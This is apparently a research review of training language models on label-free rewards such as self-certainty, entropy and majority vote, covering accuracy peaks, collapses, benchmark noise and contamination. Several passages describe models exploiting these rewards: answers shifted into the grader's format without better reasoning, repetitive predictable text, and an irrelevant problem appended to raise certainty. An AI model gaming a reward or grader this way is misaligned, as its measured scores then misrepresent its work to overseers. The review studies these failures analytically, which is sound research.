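In *No Free Lunch* (June 2025), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tracked several models past their peak accuracy. They tested three rewards: self-certainty, negative token entropy, and the average log-probability of the tokens the model wrote. They trained on the same 7,500 MATH problems as Intuitor, with 128 problems per step and eight solutions per problem. The runs lasted up to 80 steps, or about 1.4 passes through the problems, and they measured accuracy every 20 steps.

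The table gives MATH-500 accuracy in percent. Each cell lists the highest score after the start of training, the step where it occurred, and the score at step 80.

| Model | Start | Self-certainty | Average log-probability | Negative entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4 | 58.3 (step 20), then 45.4 | Collapsed by step 20 | 54.0 (step 20), collapsed by step 40 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.7 | 62.1 (step 20), then 53.2 | 70.4 (step 60), then 66.5 | 74.8 (step 40), then 70.2 |
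| Qwen3-4B | 59.1 | 57.1 (step 20), then 52.2 | 62.9 (step 40), then 57.9 | 79.8 (step 60), then 78.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math | 53.2 | 67.0 (step 80) | 66.5 (step 80) | 70.0 (step 60), then 67.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6 | 62.1 (step 20), then 49.6 | 57.9 (step 20), collapsed by step 80 | 61.9 (step 20), collapsed by step 60 |

The accuracy curves vary more than the pattern Zhang and colleagues describe, in which accuracy rises for roughly the first 20 steps and then falls below that of the starting model. Of the nine runs in the first three rows of their figures, four ended below the starting accuracy, two collapsed, and three were still well above it at step 80. Some runs peaked at step 40 or 60. The mathematics model improved throughout under two of the rewards. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its greater knowledge of the subject, but 80 steps may have been too few for it to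 decline.

Accuracy usually fell less on GSM8K. With self-certainty as the reward, Qwen2.5-3B's GSM8K accuracy rose from 64.9% to 77.8% by step 20, then dropped to 67.0%, still above its starting point. On MATH-500, the same run finished seven points below where it began.

All three rewards push the model towards lower token entropy. Zhang and colleagues prove this under simplifying assumptions and call the rewards partially equivalent. In their experiments, entropy and average reward followed nearly identical trends under all three, but accuracy differed. Qwen3-4B ended at 52.2%, 57.9% or 78.8% on MATH-500, depending on the reward.

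Zhang and colleagues' self-certainty results are hard to reconcile with Intuitor's. Both groups trained Qwen2.5-3B on the same problems with almost the same number of solutions per step, yet Zhao and colleagues reported 61.2% on MATH-500 after 58 steps and Zhang and colleagues 49.6% after 60. The groups used different training software. Zhao and colleagues also used a prompt for this model with an instruction to stop as soon as it had given its boxed answer, and the prompt that Zhang and colleagues printed has no such instruction. Either difference might matter, given how sensitive Intuitor was to its prompt and learning rate on the 7-billion-parameter model.

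The groups also disagree about which reward is safer. Zhao and colleagues found self-certainty more stable than negative entropy, which fits the Qwen2.5-3B row, where the entropy run collapsed first. But negative entropy did much better on MATH-500 with both Qwen3 models. The question was still open in October 2026, when *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) examined whether raising average self-certainty gives lasting gains. It proposes replacing the average with yes-or-no rewards based on comparisons between responses at different levels of certainty.

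### Right answers in the wrong format

Part of the early rise in *No Free Lunch* did not come from better mathematics. Zhang and colleagues sorted Qwen2.5-3B's solutions to MATH-500 by whether the answer was right and whether it was in the required box at the end.

| Step | Right answer, right format | Right answer, wrong format | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
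| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

The benchmark gives credit only for the first column, so measured accuracy rose by about six points in 20 steps. Over the same period, the number of right answers fell by two. The model had learned to put answers it could already find where the grader would see them. By step 40, it was finding 30 fewer right answers than before training, although its official score was back to about where it began. (The paper's text gives the last total as 235, which is the number of wrong answers.)

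With the Qwen3 models, the main obstacle was the length of their solutions. Zhang and colleagues allowed 3,072 tokens for a MATH-500 solution, and the untrained Qwen3-1.7B could use them all without giving a final answer. Asked for the remainder when a long polynomial is divided by $x^2 - 1$, it reached the correct answer, $-13x + 3$, after about 2,800 tokens. It then went over whether to write $3 - 13x$ instead, rechecked its signs, went over the form again and ran out of tokens. After 40 training steps with the entropy reward, it solved the problem briefly and correctly. After 80 steps, it chose a sensible method but added the $x$ terms wrongly and gave $-5x + 3$ without checking.

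The limit on length may explain why Qwen3-4B's accuracy under the entropy reward rose on one benchmark while falling on another. Its MATH-500 accuracy rose from 59.1% to 78.8% by step 80, while its AIME 2025 accuracy rose from 50.0% to 61.5% and then fell to 30.8%. Shorter reasoning would help on a test that cuts off long solutions, but it could hurt on a harder one that leaves room for them, such as AIME, where the limit was 20,480 tokens. One AIME problem was worth almost four points in this evaluation, but the fall from the peak amounts to about eight problems.

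Zhang and colleagues attribute both the rise and the fall in accuracy to the loss of 14 "transitional words", such as "but", "wait", "check", "maybe" and "alternatively", that often mark a change of direction in the reasoning. These words tend to appear where token entropy is high, so a certainty reward discourages them. Under self-certainty, their frequency fell over 80 steps from 0.054 to 0.034 in Qwen3-1.7B's solutions and from 0.007 to 0.003 in Qwen2.5-3B's. In their account, losing some of these words helps by reducing excessive second-guessing, but as the loss continues, the model starts to accept its first idea even when it is wrong.

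The polynomial example fits this account well, but Qwen3-4B's results do not. The frequency of transitional words in the model's solutions dropped from 0.053 to 0.044 in the first 20 steps and then barely changed. Its accuracy kept falling between steps 20 and 80, from 57.1% to 52.2% on MATH-500 and from 53.8% to 38.5% on AIME 2025, so something else must have contributed to that decline.

### Base and instruction-tuned models

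Qwen2.5-3B, a base model trained only to continue text, improved at first under self-certainty. Its instruction-tuned counterpart, which had further training in answering requests, declined from the start on MATH-500 and GSM8K under all three rewards. Under self-certainty, the instruction-tuned model's GSM8K accuracy fell from 86.0% to 74.5% in 80 steps.

Zhang and colleagues explain the difference by the entropy a model starts with. Instruction tuning usually lowers entropy, leaving less for a certainty reward to remove. To test this, they made intermediate models by mixing the parameters $\theta$ of the two versions,

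$$\theta = r\,\theta_{\text{instruct}} + (1 - r)\,\theta_{\text{base}},$$

and trained the mixtures with self-certainty. Those with $r$ up to 0.15 improved markedly, and their initial entropies ranged from 0.489 to 0.828. At $r = 0.2$, with an entropy of 0.436, there was little or no improvement, and the same was true of the pure instruction-tuned model, at 0.377.

The experiment shows that initial entropy is a useful predictor within this pair of models, but it does not establish that entropy is the cause. Adding more of the instruction-tuned model probably also improves formatting, and a model that already puts its answers in the right place cannot make the easy early gain that the base model did.

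The Qwen3 results are weaker evidence about base models than they seem. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang and colleagues group Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B with the base models, but their Qwen3-4B scored 50.0% on AIME 2025 before training, while Zhou and colleagues' Qwen3-4B-Base scored about 5%. Zhang and colleagues therefore probably used the versions that Alibaba had already trained to reason at length. If so, a high starting entropy or a tendency to exceed the length limit matters more than whether a model is a base model.

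Zhao and colleagues report that Intuitor improved the MATH accuracy of some instruction-tuned models. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose from 43.6% to 47.6%, and OLMo-2-7B-SFT, an open model already fine-tuned on example responses, rose from 30.2% to 37.2%. The base model Llama-3.2-3B-Base started near zero and stayed there, perhaps because it could not handle the chat format.

### How the declines differ

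Accuracy declined at different speeds across models and rewards. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-3B lost 12.9 points on MATH-500 between steps 20 and 80 under self-certainty. The same model collapsed within 20 steps when the reward was average log-probability. Qwen3-4B lost only one point from its MATH-500 peak under negative entropy. He and colleagues later found the same rise and fall across the certainty and agreement rewards they tested, though the collapse came at different times.

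Training on these rewards can make responses longer or shorter, partly depending on the reward's formula. A reward that sums the log-probabilities of all tokens favors short responses, because each token contributes a negative number. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a response of 100 tokens scores −10.5 and one of 10 tokens scores −1.05. Averaging over tokens removes this advantage, because both responses then score −0.105, but it favors padding with high-probability tokens. Adding 100 tokens with a probability of 0.99 to the longer response raises its average to −0.058.

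Zhao and colleagues saw both effects, but averaged rewards did not always produce longer responses in other experiments.

| Reward | Study and model | Response length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total log-probability | Zhao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B | Shrinks rapidly | Drops sharply |
| Average log-probability | Zhao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Grows | Falls as training destabilizes |
| Average log-probability | Zhang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B | Shrinks suddenly | Collapses by step 20 |
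| Average negative entropy | Zhao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B | Grows | Declines steadily after its peak |
| Average negative entropy | Zhang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B | Shrinks suddenly | Collapses by step 40 |
| Self-certainty from a frozen scorer | Zhao and colleagues | Jumps near step 100 | Collapses at the same point |

The two runs with average negative entropy used the same model and training problems, but responses grew longer in one and shorter in the other. Averaging therefore does not determine how a model will exploit the reward. Zhang and colleagues also report extremely large gradients, which set the size and direction of each update, in the runs that collapsed. Unstable training may have contributed to those failures as much as a gradual search for higher reward.

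Longer responses are not necessarily a bad sign. In Intuitor's main runs, the 3-billion-parameter model wrote longer solutions as its accuracy improved, and on programming problems it began to explain its reasoning before writing code. The frozen-scorer run also produced longer text, but the added text was an irrelevant problem and its solution.

Models that break down under certainty rewards tend to write text that is easy to predict, such as a single repeated character or a problem they have already solved. These rewards score every token, so random text earns little. Under majority voting, by contrast, Shafayat and colleagues' model wrote near-random text before giving 1 as its boxed answer.

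## Telling a real decline from benchmark noise and contamination

If a model's score rises by ten points and later drops by ten, training may have improved the model and then damaged it. A similar pattern can also come from chance on a small test, test answers the model memorized before this training began, or a change in how it formats its answers. Most of these alternatives cast more doubt on the early rise than on the later fall.

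### Sampling error

The problems on a benchmark are a sample of all the problems its writers could have set. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, uses this idea to work out a score's standard error, the typical gap between the measured score and the one an unlimited supply of similar problems would give. With one answer to each of $n$ problems and an accuracy of $p$, it is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{p(1-p)/n}.$$

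If a model scores 40% on the 30 problems of AIME, the standard error is 8.9 percentage points and the 95% confidence interval is about 22% to 58%.

Part of this error comes from the choice of problems and part from randomness in the model's answers. Averaging several answers to each problem shrinks only the second part. In an example of Miller's, the model's chance of solving a problem is spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and the choice of problems accounts for a third of the variance. On a 30-problem test, the standard error would then be 9.1 points with one answer per problem and 5.4 with 32, and more answers could not bring it below 5.3. Majority-vote training pushes models toward solving each problem either always or never. If a model always solves 12 of the 30 problems and never solves the other 18, the whole standard error of 8.9 points comes from the choice of problems, and extra answers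 don't reduce it.

Published error bars often measure only the randomness in a model's sampled answers. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports standard deviations on AIME 2024 of 1.8, 1.2 and 0.7 points with 16, 32 and 64 answers per problem. These show how much the score would vary on the same 30 problems, not on 30 new ones. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) found that with one answer per problem, scores on this test varied by up to 15 points between random seeds, and they recommend at least ten runs. Moving one model to different hardware changed its score by up to eight points.

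### Comparing checkpoints on the same problems

The same problems are usually hard for two checkpoints from one training run, so an unusually hard set of problems lowers both scores. Comparing the checkpoints problem by problem cancels much of this shared error. Suppose a model answers each of 30 problems once, solving 12 at its peak and 9 later. Treating the scores as independent gives a standard error of 12.2 points for the ten-point drop. If the later checkpoint fails three problems that the earlier one solved and solves no new ones, the paired standard error is only 5.5 points. If it fails six that the earlier one solved and solves three new ones, the paired standard error is 9.8 points, and the drop could easily be chance.

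A smooth accuracy curve is weaker evidence than it looks. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that every checkpoint answers the same questions, so the curve's fluctuations reflect randomness in the answers and in training, but not the error from the choice of questions. Wang also shows that pairing and averaging reduce the smallest detectable difference between typical models on a 164-question programming test from 11 points to between two and four.

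The table applies the simple unpaired formula to some of the declines described earlier. The calculation assumes one answer per problem, so it probably overstates the error.

| Run | Test | Peak to end | Drop | Standard error of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, majority vote | MATH-500 | 79.2% to 47.5% | 31.7 | 2.9 |
| Bai and colleagues, majority vote | AIME 2024 | 12.5% to 7.5% | 5.0 | 7.7 |
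| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B, self-certainty | MATH-500 | 58.3% to 45.4% | 12.9 | 3.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B, negative entropy | MATH-500 | 79.8% to 78.8% | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B, negative entropy | AIME 2025 | 61.5% to 30.8% | 30.7 | 13.2 |

Benchmark noise cannot explain the large drops on MATH-500. The AIME 2024 drop is weak evidence of a real decline by itself, and the AIME 2025 drop is only 2.3 times its standard error.

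None of these errors accounts for variation between training runs. In *Projected Distillation* (2026), three runs of one method that differed only in their training seed scored 74.9%, 31.1% and 68.8% on MATH-500. A single collapsed run might therefore be due to an unlucky seed. The decline under majority voting is more believable because several groups found it with different models.

### Picking the best checkpoint

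The highest score on a noisy accuracy curve usually overestimates true accuracy, because the best-scoring checkpoint tends to have benefited from chance. If ten checkpoints are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the highest score exceeds the true accuracy by about 1.5 standard errors on average. On AIME 2024, that is roughly two points with 32 answers per problem. With one answer per problem, the standard error is about seven points, judging by the figures in *AceReason-Nemotron*, so the highest score would be about 11 points too high on average. A model whose accuracy never changes can therefore appear to peak and then decline.

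On MATH-500, picking the best of ten checkpoints with one answer per problem would inflate Bai and colleagues' peak by only about three points. This bias matters more for smaller drops. Choosing the peak step on one set of problems and measuring the drop on another corrects for it. Sampling new answers from the chosen checkpoint also helps, but doesn't correct for the chance that the checkpoint happens to do well on those particular problems.

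Testing every pair of checkpoints for a difference creates a similar problem, since 20 checkpoints make 190 pairs and some will differ by chance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) recommends using paired comparisons and correcting for how many are made.

### Random rewards

Even a real rise in accuracy may not come from information in the reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started at 49.4% on MATH-500, with GRPO for 300 steps under five rewards. One was a coin toss that ignored the solution, and another rewarded only answers that matched a wrong majority vote.

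| Reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote of the original model | 27.1 |
| Wrong majority vote | 24.1 |
| Coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed flat or got worse when trained with random rewards or with rewards for matching incorrect majority-vote answers. Shao and colleagues also reran TTRL on ten models and found that it worked well on Qwen but often failed on other models. They did not tune its settings for each model, which may be why Zuo and colleagues saw a larger gain with Llama.

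Shao and colleagues trace much of the Qwen gain to a behavior the model already had. Before training, it wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, although it couldn't run the code. Those solutions were right 60.9% of the time, compared with only 28% for the others. Under the uninformative rewards, the share with code rose to about 90% or more. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy to 64.4% without any training.

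Random rewards can strengthen a model's existing habits because of GRPO's clipping rule. The average advantage is zero, so the rewards themselves favor no behavior. But under the clipping rule, a token's probability earns no further reward for increasing once it has grown by 20% in one round of updates. A token that starts at 0.02 reaches this limit at 0.024, while one that starts at 0.85 would have to reach 1.02, which is impossible, so the limit never affects it. Tokens that are already likely therefore tend to become more likely. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, the average gain disappeared, although individual runs still rose or fell by chance.

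Other papers dispute this account. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes clipped training on random rewards as mainly changing the model's entropy. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) emphasizes what the starting model can already do with the information in the prompt. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) lists clipping, memorized benchmarks and the strength of the starting model as competing explanations and treats the question as open.

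A 20-point rise on this model does not show that agreement or certainty carried useful information in label-free training. The margin over a random reward is a fairer measure, and for majority voting it was only 5.7 points on MATH-500.

The later fall is harder to explain this way, because the coin-toss runs stayed at high accuracy once they reached it. At 64 problems per step, 300 steps cover 19,200 problems, at least twice as many as Shafayat and colleagues' majority-vote run on DAPO had used when its accuracy peaked. The two experiments used different algorithms and settings, but the comparison suggests that a long series of updates does not by itself ruin a Qwen model. It might ruin other models, since random rewards eventually made a Llama model worse when Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment in the study described next.

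### Memorized benchmarks

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Qwen models had already seen the benchmarks by giving each model the first 60% of a problem's text and checking whether it could reproduce the rest exactly.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
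| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2% on LiveMathBench. It could hardly have solved many of those MATH-500 problems without knowing the missing text.

Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, such as long expressions with fractions and cubes. They trained on 700 problems at a time and tested on 300 others. Correct rewards steadily improved performance, which eventually exceeded the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains at most, and rewarding wrong answers quickly destroyed performance. They conclude that uninformative rewards help Qwen on MATH-500 by drawing out memorized answers. The experiment is strong evidence that the gains don't carry over to new problems, but it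 doesn't isolate memorization, because the task and the reward formula also changed. Writing code in the style of a textbook solution might be less useful for raw arithmetic than for MATH-500.

Results on AIME suggest the same thing. In Shao and colleagues' runs, random rewards and rewards for matching wrong majority-vote answers each raised accuracy on AIME 2024 by 10.2 points, but produced little gain on AIME 2025. Training on correct answers can produce the same gap. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested one such model, Oat-Zero-7B, and found that training had raised its accuracy from 20.7% to 28.0% on AIME 2024 but only from 8.7% to 8.8% on AIME 2025.

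Memorization therefore makes the early rise on older tests doubtful. It cannot by itself cause a later decline, because every checkpoint comes from a model that had already seen the same problems. But a falling MATH-500 score could reflect forgotten answers as well as worse reasoning. In the DAPO run, however, accuracy also fell on AIME 2025, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B could not complete any of the truncated problems. Forgetting old contest answers also would not explain why a model answers 1 to every question. AIME 2025 is less useful as a clean test for Qwen3, which came out after the contest.

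### Answer format

Some of the early rise in accuracy only makes up for an evaluation setup that lowered the starting score. Shao and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 49.4% on MATH-500, and Zuo and colleagues at 46.7%, but Hochlehnert and colleagues got 64.3% with a standardized setup. Measured from 64.3%, TTRL's final 83.4% is a gain of 19 points instead of 37, and the gain from coin-toss rewards is about six points instead of 21. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found such discrepancies in starting scores in several papers on reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues report that much of this model's apparent gain only brings it up to the accuracy it had without the chat template, the standard text placed around a user's message.

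A prompt can affect accuracy by changing more than the format of the answers. When Shao and colleagues put a paragraph of meaningless placeholder Latin before each question, accuracy rose from 49.4% to 68.8%. The share of answers the grader could parse rose only from 78.9% to 84.1%, so most of the improvement came from something other than format.

The cleanest way to separate a real loss of accuracy from formatting errors is to grade every solution twice, once strictly and once accepting a right answer anywhere in the text. Zhang and colleagues did this for Qwen2.5-3B in the count described earlier. After 20 steps, only one right answer was still in the wrong format, so the drop of 28 right answers over the next 20 steps was a real loss of accuracy.

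Limits on response length can distort both the rise and the later decline in measured accuracy. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, compared a 1.5-billion-parameter model before and after ordinary reinforcement learning. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, the original model hit the limit in 30.6% of its attempts and the trained model in 12.2%. Shorter solutions can therefore be mistaken for better reasoning. If responses grow longer during training, as they did in some runs that rewarded certainty, the same limit can create or exaggerate a decline.

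### A peak that depends on the measure

A model's average accuracy on single attempts can still be rising when its chance of solving a problem at least once in $k$ attempts is already falling. Suppose half the problems on a test are easy for the model and half are hard, and training makes it more reliable on the easy ones while it gradually loses the ability to solve the hard ones. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^k$.

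| Checkpoint | Chance on an easy problem | Chance on a hard problem | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.10 | 25.0% | 60.7% | **90.7%** |
| Middle | 0.70 | 0.08 | 39.0% | **63.8%** | 86.8% |
| End | 0.95 | 0.01 | **48.0%** | 52.0% | 57.4% |

Pass@1 is highest at the last checkpoint, pass@4 at the middle one, and pass@16 in the untrained model. A plot of pass@1 alone would show no decline.

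Many of the TTRL runs described earlier followed this pattern. The evidence is mixed for training that rewards correct answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training raised a 14-billion-parameter model's pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%, but one problem on a 30-problem test would account for that drop. Hochlehnert and colleagues found no consistent loss at up to ten attempts. Yang tested nine public models for statistical evidence of both an early gain and a later loss. Only one passed, narrowly, before any correction for testing nine models.

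Yang did find the effect in a larger test with 1,060 new problems and a limit of 32,000 tokens. Two 1.5-billion-parameter models began to fall behind their original versions at between about ten and 60 attempts per problem, while two 7-billion-parameter models showed no clear loss. The loss came from the 2–3% of problems on which training had made the model settle on one wrong answer. Before training, one of the small models solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, it solved one 105 times and never solved the other.

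Pass@k also needs more sampling than pass@1. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) tested one model on AIME 2024 in 16 batches of eight attempts per problem. The standard deviation across batches was 2.0 points for pass@1 and 5.5 points for pass@8.

### Controls for a convincing demonstration

*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of a related training method, recommends four controls: a random signal, equal computation, a comparison of older and newer benchmarks, and a model from outside the Qwen family. For a rise and fall under label-free rewards, a convincing experiment would include the following:

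- **Matched runs with correct and random rewards.** They should use the same model, problems and number of steps, and continue well past the suspected peak. Shao and colleagues ran this comparison for 300 steps, but they took the majority votes from the original model and never updated them. It therefore says little about what happens when a model keeps changing its own labels.
- **Several training seeds and at least one model from another family.** A collapse in one run could be bad luck, and Qwen's early gains are unusually easy to produce.
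- **Separate problems for finding the peak and measuring the fall.** The second set should have several hundred problems, with a paired comparison of the two checkpoints. If 10% of problems go from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, the five-point drop has a standard error of 1.7 points on 500 problems and 7.0 on 30.
- **Problems newer than the model's training data, or freshly generated ones.** An older benchmark alongside them would show how much of the rise depends on familiar questions.
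- **A fair starting score.** This means trying several prompts on the untrained model, grading answers with and without the format requirement, and reporting how many solutions hit the length limit at each checkpoint.
- **Both pass@1 and pass@k at every checkpoint.** Reading a sample of the solutions also helps, since it took only a few to see that the DAPO model had stopped doing mathematics.

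## Why accuracy rises first and falls later

If training only made the model give each problem's most common answer more often, the model would end up always giving the answer that won the first vote. Its final accuracy would then equal the accuracy of that vote. A majority vote is usually right more often than a single attempt, so accuracy would rise and then stay level.

He and colleagues prove a version of this for one problem, using the majority-vote reward and a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. Fully optimizing the reward for one fixed label would multiply the odds of the winning answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, and each actual update achieves part of that increase. If the same answer wins every vote and every update makes it more likely, its probability approaches 1. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) reaches the same conclusion, and both proofs hold whether or not the answer is right.

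Training on one problem at a time mostly follows this pattern. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on 25 MATH-500 problems, using a certainty reward, for 100 epochs each. On 22 of them, the model grew more confident while its preferred solution stayed right or stayed wrong. Two problems went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

In larger runs, accuracy has ended both above and below the prediction. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* reports that the first 64-sample vote of Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right on 66.4% of MATH-500, but Zuo and colleagues' training raised single-attempt accuracy to 83.4%. It gives 74.7% for the initial vote of Qwen3-4B-Base, while Bai and colleagues' run with that model ended at 47.5%. The two groups may have sampled answers differently, but that is unlikely to explain a 27-point gap. Some process must turn wrong majorities into right ones early in training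 and do the reverse later.

### Problems that settle at different speeds

A peak can appear even if no majority ever changes. Take a problem with two possible answers. Let $p$ be the probability that a sample gives the correct one, and $M(p)$ the chance that it wins a vote of $k$ samples, with $k$ odd. Suppose each update raises the log odds of the winning answer, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ for the correct one, by a small amount $\eta$. The correct answer's log odds then go up by $\eta$ with probability $M(p)$ and down by $\eta$ otherwise, an average change of $\eta(2M(p)-1)$. A small change in log odds changes $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much. If $t$ is the number of steps multiplied by $\eta$, then

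$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)\,(2M(p)-1).$$

The equation has the same form if $p$ is the probability of the wrong answer, so it describes whichever answer is in the majority. With three votes, $M(p) = 3p^2 - 2p^3$. $p$ changes slowly when a problem is nearly settled, because $p(1-p)$ is close to zero, and when the answers are nearly tied, because $2M(p)-1$ is close to zero. It changes fastest when the leading answer has a probability of about 0.77.

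Suppose that the model answers half the problems correctly 70% of the time and the other half 48%. In the first half, the correct answer wins the vote 78% of the time, so its probability climbs quickly. In the second half, it wins 47% of the time, so the rewards for the two answers nearly cancel and its probability falls slowly at first. For three votes, the equation has an exact solution in which $s^2(3-s)/(1-s)^3$ grows in proportion to $e^{3t}$, where $s = (2p-1)^2$. This solution gives the following path.

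| Training time $t$ | Problems starting at 0.70 | Problems starting at 0.48 | Accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

Accuracy peaks at 0.667 just after $t = 2$ and then falls toward 0.50, while agreement, the probability of the more likely answer averaged over problems, keeps rising toward 1. Agreement measured in groups of three samples would start higher, at 0.77, because when only two answers are possible, the most common one always gets at least two of the three votes.

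Accuracy ends below its start in this example because the initial majority is right on only half the problems. If three-quarters of the problems were the easier ones, accuracy would start at 0.645, peak at about 0.81 and settle at 0.75. The later fall depends on the wrong majorities being closer to a tie than the right ones. If half the problems started at 0.55 and half at 0.20, the second group would lose accuracy first, and overall accuracy would dip before rising to 0.50.

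The equation assumes that each problem has only two possible answers, although real problems have many, that problems are independent, and that a narrow win moves the odds as far as a wide one. It also follows the average path, although luck in a few early votes could push a problem from 0.48 to above 0.5. If $p$ is controlled by its log odds, an ordinary policy-gradient update multiplies the speed of the movement by a further factor of $p(1-p)$, and GRPO multiplies it by roughly the square root of that factor. These slowdowns change the height and timing of the peak, but not which answer each problem settles on.

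Some evidence suggests that accuracy rises at first mostly because the model learns to give its majority-vote answer more often in a single attempt. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, 20 steps of majority-vote training raised Qwen3-4B-Base's single-attempt accuracy on MATH-500 by 23.7 points, but raised the accuracy of its 64-sample vote by only 2.6 points.

The equation predicts the fall in accuracy less well. Without overturned majorities, accuracy can only fall back to the level of the initial vote, but *Co-rewarding* recorded a sharp decline in the vote's own accuracy on three Qwen models. The equation also mispredicts the effect of vote size. Raising $k$ from 3 to 65 in the example makes the peak earlier, at about $t = 0.4$, and lowers it to 0.61, because a larger vote decides close problems more firmly. In Bai and colleagues' runs, however, larger votes delayed the collapse.

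### Habits that spread from one problem to another

In Shafayat and colleagues' DAPO run, accuracy peaked before the model had trained on any problem twice, so its answers to a given problem could not have drifted toward the majority answer through repeated training on that problem. Any effect that had built up by then must have carried over from one problem to another.

It can do so because a model has one set of parameters for all problems. Each update adds up the gradients, or directions of change, from the whole batch. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* measured how much a problem's own gradient contributes to the change in the model's answers to it. With 64 to 128 problems in the batch, the share was between 0.09% and 0.38% on two Qwen3 models. In the first batch of the Qwen3-4B-Base run, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, but the update was still estimated to raise the expected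 correctness reward on 82% of them.

This explains how training can make a model more accurate than its initial vote. Of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, the untrained model's vote was wrong on 66 and right on 68. After 20 steps of training, 13 of the 66 wrong answers had become right, and only three of the 68 right answers had become wrong. Hardly any of the 134 problems were in the training set.

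Wrong labels do little damage early on because they push in unrelated directions. Suppose that a share $\varepsilon$ of the $B$ problems in a batch have wrong labels. Let $R$ be the size of the resulting sideways push relative to the update that correct answers would give. Then

$$R^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g},$$

where $s_e$ and $s_g$ are the typical sizes of one problem's error and of its correct gradient. The alignments $\rho_e$ and $\rho_g$ are near 0 if different problems push in unrelated directions and 1 if they all push the same way. When $\rho_e = 0$, $R$ shrinks toward zero as the batch grows, however many labels are wrong. When $\rho_e$ is positive, $R$ levels off at $\varepsilon(s_e/s_g)\sqrt{\rho_e/\rho_g}$, and no batch size removes it.

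For Qwen3-4B-Base before training, correct gradients had an average alignment of 0.022 on problems where the majority answer was right and 0.0066 on problems where it was wrong. For the majority vote's errors, the averages were 0.0004 and 0.0002, about the same as for a random reward.

A second experiment, on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, changed which rewards were wrong while keeping their number fixed. Reversing 20% of the correct rewards at random left the expected direction of the update unchanged. Reversing the same share for the longest correct solutions and the shortest incorrect ones cut the update's cosine with the correct direction to 0.29. When 31% were reversed this way, the cosine was −0.13, so the update pointed slightly the wrong way.

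Certainty rewards have a shared error from the start, because they favor confident-looking text on every problem. Intuitor's self-certainty reward had a cosine of only 0.54 with the correct direction on Qwen2.5-7B, rising to 0.96 once the analysis removed the effect of response length. Zhao and colleagues' original recipe had failed on this model.

A majority vote can also reward the same wrong answer on many unrelated problems. Suppose the model sometimes answers 1 whatever the question. Three 1s among 16 samples may be enough to win on a hard problem, where the other guesses scatter, but a single 1 loses to 15 correct answers on an easy one.

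The Price equation, from evolutionary biology, gives the effect on the habit's frequency. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive it for reinforcement learning and find that its estimates closely match what happens to traits in models trained with GRPO. For a small update that reweights the sampled answers, it comes down to

$$\Delta f \approx \eta\, f\, \bar{A},$$

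where $f$ is the share of samples with the habit and $\bar{A}$ is their average advantage. On the hard problem, the three 1s have an advantage of +2.08, so the habit changes by $+0.39\eta$. On the easy one, the single 1 has −3.87, which gives $-0.24\eta$. If these changes carried over equally to every problem, the habit would spread whenever more than about 38% of the problems were of the hard kind. It would then reach problems that the model used to get right.

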